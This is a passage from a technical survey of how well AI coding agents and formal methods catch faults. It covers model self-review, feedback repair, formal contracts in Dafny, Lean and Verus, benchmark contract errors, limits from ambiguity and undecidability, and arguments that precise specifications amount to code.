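| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the broken code itself. It is 15 points for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. For Claude Fable 5, it is 9 points and could be due to chance. Harder requests therefore seem to account for about half of the increase for Claude Fable 5 and a little over a third for GPT-6 Astra. Starting a new conversation on the broken code didn't help, so the agent's memory of its earlier reasoning was not the cause.

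### Reviewing finished code

A second agent could review each change before the next request. To test this, the researchers had each of the ten models review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests. On average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

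| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Both members of a pair judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |

GLM-5.3 accepted nearly everything. GPT-6 Astra rejected most of the wrong code, but it rejected correct code at almost the same rate. The three OpenAI models also accepted their own wrong implementations much more often (68% to 82%) than those of other models (37% to 52%).

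The mistakes were hard to find because an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished, so those its own tests could catch were mostly gone. Some of the "wrong" code may also have failed only because a hidden test was too strict, which no reviewer could detect from the specification. The 53% is therefore a poor guide to how well models review code in general, but it does reflect how well they find the mistakes that a second reviewer would be there to catch.

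Tests written from the specification didn't solve the problem. In a related trial, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote test suites for single requests, and the developers' correct code passed only 30% of them. A suite rejects a correct program if one of its tests is wrong, so this result can be consistent with *TestSuiteBench*, where 94.4% of the same model's tests were valid. If each test independently has a 94.4% chance of being valid, a suite of 20 has only a 32% chance of being entirely valid.

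Implementing, testing and judging therefore need separate measurements. GPT-6 Astra's programs passed 92.7% of the reference tests in *TestSuiteBench*, but its test suites detected only 50.1% of the mutants, and as a reviewer in the chain experiments it did barely better than chance. These results aren't directly comparable, because they measure different tasks. The abilities do seem related, since the two models that wrote the best programs in *TestSuiteBench* also wrote the strongest test suites, and the two that wrote the worst programs wrote the weakest. But an agent's success at writing code is weak evidence that it will notice the cases where its code fails. *Building to the Test* adds that even strong tests don't make up for this if they leave out a requirement, because the agent may not check that requirement independently.

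One reason for the difference is that a single piece of general code can handle many cases. A loop over all the paths in ast-grep handles two files as easily as one, even if the programmer never thought about two. A test suite checks that case only if someone decides to pass two files. A reviewer has to find the one case that the author overlooked, usually by reasoning much as the author did.

### One message from outside

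The researchers also tested a minimal outside check. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models and was statistically clear for seven of the ten.

After GPT-6 Astra repaired a silent miss, it failed the next request 5.1% of the time, about as often as after verified work, compared with 28.2% when the repair didn't succeed. But more than half of the misses remained after the repair round, and agents sometimes broke other behaviour while looking for the fault. The share of chains in which a working test broke rose by 3 to 9 points.

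Repeating the message helped less each time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their misses after one message and between 54% and 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as sending the bare message three times. An agent can use a test's name to identify which behaviour to reconsider, but the name may sometimes also supply information that the specification left unclear, so these repairs may not all reflect better reasoning about the same text.

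In the experiment, the message came from hidden tests. A user wouldn't have these, but could try the new feature and report that it doesn't work. Such reports needn't always be right. When the researchers also rejected one in ten correct submissions at random, the share of chains that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra completed fell by at most 2 percentage points, because the code still worked after about 98% of the needless repairs. Rejecting half of the correct submissions eliminated most of the benefit.

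## Turning a request into a formal specification

Agents' own tests and reviews miss many faults. Lahiri proposes a firmer check called intent formalization. A model translates the request into a machine-checkable specification, and software then checks the code against it. He argues that people can't review code as fast as models now write it, so checkable specifications are the only safeguard that scales.

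A model can write a specification before any code exists. *Requirements Development and Formalization for Reliable Code Generation* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system in which one agent refines the request, a second turns it into logical formulas, and a third writes code to satisfy them. A model can also write a specification for existing code. Lahiri reports that models wrote conditions on functions' outputs from English descriptions, and that these conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of large Java projects.

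### From single examples to complete languages

Suppose someone asks for a function that finds the elements two lists share. The simplest checkable specifications are a test and a runtime assertion:

```python
assert common([3, 4, 5, 6], [5, 7, 4, 10]) == [4, 5]     # a test

def common(a, b):
    result = ...                                         # the model's code
    assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)        # a runtime assertion
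    return result
```

The test covers one input, while the assertion runs on every call and so covers whatever inputs occur in use. However, the assertion detects a fault only when the fault happens, and it slows the program down.

Property-based testing checks whether a program follows a general rule on thousands of random inputs before anyone uses the program. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a rule that no item in a sorting function's output may be larger than the next. This rule would expose many sorting faults, but a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

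A logical contract can cover every input. It has a precondition, which inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. Contracts can include statements about all numbers or all lists, which no program could check by testing every case. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, try to prove that a program meets its contract. The proof assistant Lean can express the same contracts, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof.

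A domain-specific language goes further, because its descriptions are complete enough for software to generate the code. A system called 3DGen uses models to translate English standards for network messages into such a language. A verified compiler then produces C or Rust code that reads the messages. Lahiri reports that this has worked for 20 standard formats. The generated code is certain to match the description, so any mistake in the description ends up in the code.

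### Soundness and completeness

A contract is sound if it never rejects correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all wrong behaviour. Some authors swap the two names. Neither property is enough alone, because a contract that accepts everything is sound and one that rejects everything is complete.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, estimates both properties from tests, without needing the program. Let T be a set of correct input-output pairs (i, o), and let T′ contain the same inputs with altered outputs, (i, o′). Then a contract S

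is sound on T if S accepts every (i, o) in T, and has

completeness = (number of pairs in T′ that S rejects) / (number of pairs in T′).

His tool makes up to five altered outputs per test through small random changes, such as adding or removing a list item. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove that the test's input satisfies the contract when paired with each output. An altered output counts as rejected if the proof fails for it but succeeds for the correct output.

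One of the contracts he tested was for the common elements of two arrays. GPT-4 had written it, and in simplified form it has two postconditions:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a[..] && x in b[..]
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] != result[j]
```

The first requires everything in the result to be in both arrays, and the second rules out repeats. Neither requires the result to include everything the arrays share. The repair is to change the first arrow, "if x is in the result, then it is in both arrays," into a two-way one, "x is in the result exactly when it is in both arrays":

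```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> x in a[..] && x in b[..]
```

For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the two versions compare as follows:

| Output | Correct? | One-way contract | Two-way contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [6] | No | Rejects | Rejects |

Expert reviewers gave the one-way contract their top rating, "strong," but it scored 0.6 for completeness. GPT-4 also wrote a program, and Dafny proved that the program met the contract, but it could have proved the same of a program that always returns an empty list.

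The estimate depends on the tests. In the same collection, someone had miscopied the cube of 5 as 25, so a correct contract failed the soundness check. An altered output can also happen to be right. Both versions above accept [5, 4], which is fine if the order doesn't matter, but a tool that counted this output as wrong would lower a good contract's score. Small random changes to outputs also may not resemble the mistakes that programmers and models make.

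Faulty contracts are common even in benchmarks that experts have reviewed. Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of the 1,006 contracts in VeriContest (13.1%) while building it. One contract, for a problem about using up tomato and cheese slices in burgers, accepted an empty answer, which indicates that no solution exists, even when there was one. They fixed it by again replacing a one-way implication with a two-way one.

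*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found a much higher error rate in CLEVER, a benchmark that pairs 161 HumanEval problems with contracts in Lean. The paper judged 80 of the contracts wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. In 48 cases, the intended requirement had been expressed incorrectly in Lean. Fifteen contracts, for example, used "and" where they needed "if … then." With that mistake, "if the list has items, then the result is the largest of them" would become "the list has items and the result is the largest of them," which no program can satisfy when given an empty list.

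Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of these faults. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, still proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed contracts. Sosso and colleagues found the other faults by comparing the contracts with each other and with the English descriptions.

### What a proof covers

A proof settles every edge case that its contract covers. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the reversed number doesn't fit. After the function has dealt with the sign, its loop is essentially this:

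```rust
while cur != 0 {
    res = res * 10 + cur % 10;     // return 0 if this does not fit
    cur = cur / 10;
}
```

For the input 123, the pair (cur, res) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that neither number is negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the right answer. It holds at the start, each pass preserves it, and when cur reaches 0 the answer is res. This short proof works for any starting number, so it covers all 4.3 billion possible inputs, including 1,534,236,469, whose reversal is too large.

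The proof has to deal with overflow because the translation from Rust to Lean turns overflow into an explicit failure. Unlike Bentley's proof of binary search, a proof of this kind would fail on the faulty midpoint line unless the contract limited the size of the array. VeriContest's contract for one binary search problem allows at most 100,000 items, so the faulty line would pass.

A proof can't show that the contract matches what the person wanted. The digit-reversing function returns 0 both for the input 0 and for numbers whose reversal doesn't fit, so the caller can't tell from the result which case occurred. Some users would prefer an error when the reversal doesn't fit. The existing program doesn't raise one, and a program that did would violate this contract. The proof also doesn't cover what surrounds the program, such as databases and outside libraries, which are rarely verified.

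### Whether the contract or the proof is harder

VeriContest scores the steps separately. To test contract writing, Xie and colleagues gave each model the English description and compared its contract with the reference. For the proof task, the model received a correct program and contract and had to add the invariants and other steps that Verus needs. In the combined task, it wrote everything from the description. Five of the ten models, each with one attempt per problem and no feedback, scored:

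| Model | Contract | Code | Proof | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.16% | 97.51% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.24% | 95.43% | 12.52% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.56% | 94.14% | 12.92% | 3.68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.85% | 83.90% | 6.36% | 1.49% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.40% | 82.50% | 4.57% | 0.20% |

By this measure, GPT-5.5 found proofs much harder than contracts. But people who use a verifier keep working after the first error message. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate on proofs rose to 48.5% when it could revise each proof up to ten times using Verus's messages.

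Newer models have almost closed the rest of the gap. Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for the verification company Asymptotic, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 49 of them within ten attempts each, including 18 on the first. They also translated the whole benchmark into Lean, where Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The model may have remembered some of the Verus proofs, which had been public since May, but it could not have remembered the Lean proofs because none existed.

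VERINA, a Lean benchmark with 189 tasks, shows the same trend. The best proof score in its original 2025 evaluation was 4.9%. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that runs an unmodified Claude model and proved or refuted all 189 tasks. The system also settled 113 of the 143 CLEVER tasks that would run in its version of Lean. A refutation means the benchmark's program doesn't satisfy its contract. An earlier system had refuted 23 of the VERINA tasks, so this mistake is not rare.

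These benchmarks contain problems that are relatively easy to prove. Xie and colleagues attempted 1,360 problems for VeriContest and dropped 354 because a coding agent and human experts couldn't verify them within about 40 minutes. Nearly half of the dropped problems needed a proof that a method always finds the best possible answer.

Ganguly and colleagues built a harder set from other programs for LeetCode problems. Given 30 minutes for each statement, their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that gave an explicit contract. A model wrote the statements, and the only check for false ones was an automatic search for counterexamples, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

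Results for contract writing vary much more, largely because of how researchers score it. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on HumanEval, using the proof assistant Rocq. A contract passed if a model could prove that the contract accepted all the correct outputs and couldn't prove that it accepted any wrong ones. The best model scored 28.05%. But even with contracts that experts had written, the best model could prove that they accepted all the correct outputs for only 30.49% of problems. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs at least as much as the quality of the contracts.

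Sosso and colleagues had three coding agents write contracts for the CLEVER problems and judge whether each was a reasonable reading of the description. Across their runs, the agents produced a valid contract for 87.0% to 98.8% of the problems. The researchers inspected the judgements of the strongest agent, Claude Code, and found them reliable. On the 78 problems with sound contracts and no other defects, the two stronger agents proved programs correct about 90% of the time. The CLEVER problems are short and well known, so the rates would probably be lower for new software.

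So the proof is harder to get right in one attempt, but a verifier reports each failure and the model can try again for a dollar or two. A wrong contract produces no error message, so for current models the contract is probably the more serious obstacle, though the evidence is incomplete. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 finished contracts, and they don't yet know how far their results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the contracts from scratch.

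A valid contract can still differ from the one the user has in mind. On the 80 CLEVER problems with sound reference contracts, Claude Code wrote a valid contract for 77 in its first two runs, but matched the reference on only 61. In many cases, the description allowed both readings. The agents seldom failed because they couldn't prove that the two contracts matched. About half of the reasons for the differences concerned the boundary of the allowed inputs, such as what the function should do with an input the description doesn't mention. When Claude Code was told to list every reasonable reading, its matches rose only from 61 to 65.

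### Who can confirm a contract

Lahiri argues that only the user can decide whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. His own measure of soundness and completeness still depends on somebody to supply the correct outputs.

An existing program can sometimes supply correct outputs for checking a contract. If new code must reproduce the old program's behaviour, the old program's outputs are correct by definition, and the contract must accept them. Xie and colleagues used a similar check. Contest sites had already accepted every reference program in VeriContest, so a proof that a program met its contract also showed that the contract accepted that program's outputs. This supports soundness but not completeness, because a contract that accepts every output would also pass. Comparison with an old program also fails when the user wants to change its behaviour,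 as with TSV import in the OpenRefine task.

Another approach is to derive the contract twice and compare the results. Sampling several contracts and taking the most common one can fail for the same reason as majority voting on programs. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a problem that asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 contracts from Qwen3.6-Flash, eight shared a mistake that allowed −1 for every list, and only five were correct. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the answer is 1, but the most common contract also accepted −1.

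Their method makes it harder for the model to repeat a mistake. Software splits the model's first attempts into fragments and uses them to build two small formal languages, designed so that the same contract has a different structure in each. The model writes the contract separately in both languages, and the method accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On an extended version of HumanEval, 81% of the contracts accepted from Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning passed the researchers' tests for correctness, compared with 70% for voting. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 52% and 42%.

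The method accepted a contract for only 30% of the tasks, while voting did so for 73%. But the models' first attempts included a correct contract for only 39% of the tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones. The method's caution is useful because a person can review the tasks it leaves unresolved, whereas a wrong contract can let a faulty program through. Dai and colleagues tested only small models, and stronger ones may gain less. Both versions also come from the same English sentence, so they can agree even if the model misreads it. If the model reads "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number, it can express that reading correctly in two languages, and the solver will confirm that they match even if the user meant something else.

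That leaves the user, who can seldom check a contract by reading it. The median VeriContest contract is 26 lines long, for a program of 33 lines. Even specialists in verification initially disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions they reviewed by hand, and 10 of those 21 turned out to be incomplete. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

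TiCoder is based on the idea that judging an example is easier than reading a formal specification. A user who rejects [2, 2] as the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] has confirmed the rule against repeats without reading any logic. Users could check contracts in the same way, by judging altered outputs. The faulty contract for common elements accepted [4] when the correct answer was [4, 5]. The expert reviewers missed the fault in the formula, but a user shown that output could have rejected it at a glance.

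## Limits that follow from missing information and from undecidability

None of the methods so far, whether sampling, asking, testing or proving, closes every gap between a request and a correct program. Better models may close more of these gaps, but critics argue that some will remain however good the models become. They give three reasons: the information that the request leaves out, the limits on what algorithms can determine about programs, and the precision that programming demands.

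### The best possible guess

The information argument has two premises:

1. A request allows several behaviours, and the person wants one of them.
2. The programmer has to deliver a single program, and knows nothing about the person's choice except how likely each behaviour is.

It follows that the programmer can't succeed more often than the likeliest behaviour is the right one. If the person wants behaviour i with probability pᵢ, and the programmer picks it with probability qᵢ, the chance of a match is

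Σ qᵢpᵢ ≤ max pᵢ,

because a weighted average of the pᵢ can't exceed the largest of them. The limit applies to behaviour and not to the text of the code. *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (2026) makes the same distinction for Fano's inequality, a related result in information theory.

Small gaps add up quickly. If a request leaves three independent choices open and the usual default is right 80% of the time for each, the best guess is to use all three defaults, which succeeds about 51% of the time (0.8³). With ten such choices, it succeeds about 11% of the time. Real choices are often related, so the best possible success rate with three 80% defaults can range from 40%, if the exceptions all fall on different requests, to 80%, if they all fall on the same ones.

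A model can also fall short of the 51% ceiling. If it samples each reading as often as people want that reading, it matches a single choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and all three choices only 31% of the time. Taking the most common of many samples would raise the rate for all three to the ceiling.

*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) contains a clean case of missing information. The task gave one example, in which "worCiqshrbrgrplzaaBirqvwic" should become "wor". Two rules fit:

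```python
s[:3]                      # the first three characters
re.split("[A-Z]", s)[0]    # everything before the first capital letter
```

For the next string, "htvpAsgrwbsoeigjvtryhtfp", the rules give "htv" and "htvp". The model chose "htv", but the answer was "htvp". The strings are meaningless, so knowledge of the world could not have helped. The paper concludes that asking the user would be better.

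The argument also applies to human programmers, since a person who saw only that one example would have had to guess too. Tools that build programs from examples had the same problem long before language models. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) lists the two usual remedies as ranking the candidate programs by likelihood and showing the user an input on which they produce different outputs.

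### Raising the ceiling

The second premise is the weak one, because a programmer usually has other information. Suppose 60% of people who write "remove duplicates" want to keep one copy of each number, 40% want to remove every number that appears more than once, and each person always means the same thing. A model can then interpret at most 60% of strangers' requests correctly. If the person explained what they meant in an earlier conversation that the model can look up, the limit rises to 100%, even though the model and the request are the same.

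The table shows what other information would do for the request with three open choices:

| What the programmer has | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| Only the request | 51% |
| The answer to one question | 64% |
| The answers to two questions | 80% |
| Context that makes each default 95% reliable | 86% |
| Permission to offer the five likeliest programs | 93% |
| The answers to all three questions | 100% |

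A model can offer several programs instead of having to choose one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) instructs a model to give up to five interpretations of a request, with an answer for each. The user still has to tell the answers apart, which is hard if they differ only on an unusual input.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

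value = (expected result of the best action after the answer) − (expected result of the best action now).

In the table, the first question is worth 64% − 51% = 13 percentage points, before subtracting anything for the user's time. A question's value depends on the user's purpose. If someone wants a picture of a family having breakfast for a furniture catalogue, asking about the breakfast table is worth more than asking about the food.

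M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask about details that they had deleted from image descriptions. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped users match a reference picture significantly better than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. So a model can learn which questions are valuable. But the gain may not carry over to code, because an image can be nearly right, whereas one wrong choice can make a program fail a whole test suite.

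### What running the code cannot reveal

A coding agent gathers a great deal of information by running its code, and one might hope that enough testing would make up for a vague request. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, prove that it won't, under certain assumptions. They compare an agent that writes and runs its own tests with one that always delivers the right program. Over T attempts, the agent's total shortfall is at most

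β√(T·Γ) + T·Δ.

Γ measures what the agent doesn't yet know about its surroundings, such as how a library behaves, and β is a constant that depends on the task. The term containing Γ and β, once divided by T, shrinks toward zero as T grows, because the agent learns something from each run. Δ is the loss caused by ambiguity in the description, and it is the same on every attempt.

To estimate Δ, they compared the success rates of agents that got feedback from the benchmark's real tests and agents that got it only from tests they had written themselves:

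| Benchmark | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard (tasks that use many libraries) | 30.68% |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim (quantum programming) | 16.08% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5.26% |
| LeetCodeDataset | about 0% |

The LeetCode descriptions include worked examples, which probably explains the last row. When the researchers added test descriptions with examples to the quantum tasks, the gain from ten rounds of feedback rose from 3.21 to 7.13 percentage points.

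These estimates measure more than missing information. An agent that writes poor tests does worse even when the description is clear, and two of the models hardly improved with their own tests. Defective tests could also make the estimates too high or too low, since an agent may fail them because it lacks a hidden detail or pass them from memory.

The definition of Δ is also pessimistic because it assumes an agent that samples readings in proportion to their probability. In the example with three choices, that agent picks the wrong combination 69% of the time. An agent that always picked the most likely combination would be wrong 49% of the time, so some of what the paper calls "irreducible regret" is avoidable.

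Menet and colleagues suggest estimating Δ while the agent works, from how often its later programs behave differently, and asking the user for clarification when the estimate is high. On the first two benchmarks, the estimates were 27.07% and 11.66%, fairly close to the figures in the table. But the estimate is zero whenever all the programs share a wrong reading, which is the semantic collapse that Richter and Papadakis measured.

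The information argument is therefore sound, but it applies only when a programmer can neither ask nor look anything up, and it applies equally to people and models. Asking doesn't help if the person being asked hasn't decided what the program should do, as with the list that contains both 1 and 1.0.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The undecidability argument applies even when the specification is complete. It starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose someone had written a perfect checker called halts. Then anyone could write this:

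```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):    # would it stop, given its own text?
        while True:
            pass                   # then run forever
    return "done"                  # otherwise stop
```

When contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and it stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't be perfect.

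Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Correct handling of edge cases is such a property, as a small change to a familiar function shows:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    if numbers == []:
        run(other_program)         # ignore whatever it produces
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
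```

This function is correct on every list except possibly the empty one, where it returns an answer only if other_program stops. A tool that could always tell whether such functions handle the empty list would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it handles all its edge cases, and a language model is an algorithm, so no language model can either. This argument rules out some claims that vendors might make. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes having students look for systems whose advertised abilities would violate the theorem, and gives automated code review as an example where guarantees can never be complete. Using a language model does not avoid the limit, as *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) acknowledges about its own method for checking a model's reasoning.

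Undecidability does not imply that models must keep making mistakes on edge cases, because the theorem concerns a single procedure that has to give a correct yes or no for every possible program. A checker can avoid this limit by sometimes answering "unknown", as verifiers do. A programmer can avoid it even more easily by choosing which programs to write. The digit-reversing loop stops because its number gets shorter on every pass, and a programmer who writes only loops like that can prove that each of them stops.

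The theorem also has different consequences for finding a fault than for ruling out all faults. If a program gives a wrong answer on some input, and the right answers are known, a search that tries every input and gradually gives each run more time will eventually find that input. If there is no such input, the search may never end. Failure to stop is harder to detect, because no finite run shows that a program would run forever, though a proof sometimes can.

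In practice, the size of a search is usually a more serious obstacle than undecidability. A computer that tests a billion inputs per second could check the digit-reversing function on all 4.3 billion inputs in a few seconds. For a function of two 64-bit integers, the same test would take about 10²² years, even if every run were certain to stop.

### How well models judge whether programs stop

*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) applies the halting problem to language models, arguing that a model's confident answer about whether code will stop is statistical inference rather than verification. This fairly describes an answer without a proof, but it doesn't show how often such answers are right.

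Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, measured this on 2,328 C programs from an annual competition for verification tools. About two-thirds of the programs always stop, and the rest run forever on at least some inputs. The competition punishes overconfidence:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly "always stops" | +2 |
| Correctly "can run forever", with a valid witness | +1 |
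| "Unknown", or "can run forever" with an invalid witness | 0 |
| Wrongly "can run forever" | −16 |
| Wrongly "always stops" | −32 |

A witness is a machine-checkable description of an endless run, given as a graph of program states that contains a cycle. Under these scoring rules, answering "always stops" gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%. The researchers therefore sampled ten answers per program and changed the verdict to "unknown" unless all ten agreed.

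GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only PROTON, the tool that had won the competition. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning, scored 546. But when the two newer models correctly answered that a program could run forever, GPT-5's witness was valid only 41.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5's only 40.7%.

The format may explain some of the invalid witnesses. On 40 short programs that can run forever, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid graph on 80% of single attempts. When it could instead write a condition for the inputs that cause the endless run, such as "x is negative and y is zero", it was exactly right 87% of the time. All the models scored lower on longer programs. GPT-5 made most of its mistakes on programs that run several threads at once.

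The comparison with the dedicated tools is only approximate, because the models ran outside the official competition and without its limits on computing time. Competition programs are also easier to analyse than most software. According to *Non-Termination Proving* (2025), which extends such analysis to 100 million lines of code, the makers of two leading tools confirmed that nobody had ever deployed them on a real program.

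Newer systems combine a model with a checker, so that a user doesn't have to trust the model. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, have the model propose a ranking function, a quantity that gets smaller on every pass through a loop and can't shrink forever. One of their examples is

```c
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

If x starts at 3 and y at −2, x takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 0. Because x rises at first, x alone doesn't prove that the loop stops. The proof uses a pair of numbers, ordered like words in a dictionary. The first number is 1 − y while y is zero or less and 0 after that, and the second is x. Here the pairs are (3, 3), (2, 5), (1, 6), (0, 6), (0, 5) and (0, 3), each smaller than the one before.

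Software checks each proposal and returns any error to the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system proved that 333 of 358 programs stop, 22 more than the tool that won the 2026 competition. Between them, the system and that tool proved that 346 stop. When the system finds no proof, it outputs "unknown". It has to do this for some programs if it is never to give a wrong answer.

All 358 programs stop, so this test can't show how the system handles endless loops. Li and colleagues also leave out integer overflow, as is customary in this field. Their proofs, like Bentley's proof of binary search, are therefore about mathematical integers, and someone has to check for overflow separately.

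### Theorems about every language model

A broader claim is that every language model must fail somewhere. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that mathematics rules out a model that never hallucinates, meaning one that never gives a false answer. Their main proof follows *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) in using diagonalization, the technique behind contrary. List all the models and all the questions, then define the right answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. With three models and three questions, it looks like this:

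| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| "Right" answers | no | yes | yes |

The "right" answers are the opposites of those in bold. The same construction works for an infinite list, whatever the models' design or training.

Given any list of models, the proof constructs a set of right answers on which they all fail. Because it chooses those answers to contradict the models, it doesn't show that any of them fails on the questions people actually ask. A fourth model that answered "no, yes, yes" would get everything in the table right, and the proof also shows that a program can compute the right answers for the infinite list.

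Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions. Their proof assigns question k to model k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model gets only one question and the proof doesn't work as written. It is easy to repair by assigning the questions so that every model gets infinitely many. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem.

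Suzuki and colleagues show why infinitely many failures may not matter. Suppose half of all requests are one sentence long, a quarter are two sentences, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that failed on every request longer than 20 sentences would fail on infinitely many possible requests, but on only about one in a million of those it received. They prove that suitable training on enough good data can make the probability of failure as small as desired if the distribution of input lengths is known. They assume nothing about patterns in language, so their proof could require an impractical amount of data.

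A low average probability of error is less reassuring for software than for conversation, because edge cases are rare by definition and attackers deliberately look for them. The inputs that triggered the PHP flaws, for example, would hardly ever occur by chance.

Mohsin and colleagues also prove that any model that answers every halting question with yes or no is wrong on infinitely many of them. If it were wrong on only finitely many, someone could correct those answers with a lookup table and so solve the halting problem. But a model can answer "I don't know", which *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues shouldn't simply count as a wrong answer.

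Another of their theorems concerns arbitrary facts, such as the results of coin tosses. A model has to learn each one separately, so the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. Software contains many such facts, including the function name get_annotation in the Pylint task. A model could not work out that name by reasoning. But the theorem limits only what a model can know from training, so an agent could still read the name if it were in the project or the request.

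Undecidability limits any programmer and any tool, and people have no known way around it. It rules out a guarantee that covers all programs, but a programmer or tool may still write a particular program correctly or prove that it is correct.

### Whether a precise request is already a program

The third argument is that even if a model could write perfect code, the person would still have most of the work to do. Its premises are that someone has to decide every behaviour that matters, and that deciding them precisely is the hard part of programming. If so, replacing a programming language with English changes the notation but doesn't remove the difficulty.

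The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978), argued that formal notation is a help rather than a burden because a few simple rules can exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. In his account, mathematics stagnated while it relied on words and advanced rapidly once it had symbols. He also warned that changing how people communicate with machines can increase the work on both sides. He suspected that machines people could program in their native languages would be as "damned difficult to make as they would be to use."

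Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, such as working out what the program should do, and accidental ones, such as expressing it in a programming language. If accidental work takes up a share a of the total, removing it completely makes the whole job 1/(1 − a) times as fast, which is twice as fast if a is 50% and ten times as fast if a is 90%. Brooks doubted that the share was anywhere near 90%. He also noted that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and formal contracts have the same weakness.

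James Bennett's 2026 essay *Let's talk about LLMs* applies this to current models, citing Brooks's rule of thumb that coding takes one-sixth of the time on a software task. If models reduced coding time to zero and changed nothing else, the work would go only 1.2 times as fast. But models would probably change the rest too, because it includes testing and fixing, which coding agents also do.

Gabriella Gonzalez, in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), tests the argument on Symphony, an OpenAI system for managing coding agents. OpenAI published a specification and invited people to have an agent build the system from it. Gonzalez found that much of the document was really code in disguise, including lists of database fields and formulas such as this one for the delay before a retry:

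delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), max_retry_backoff_ms)

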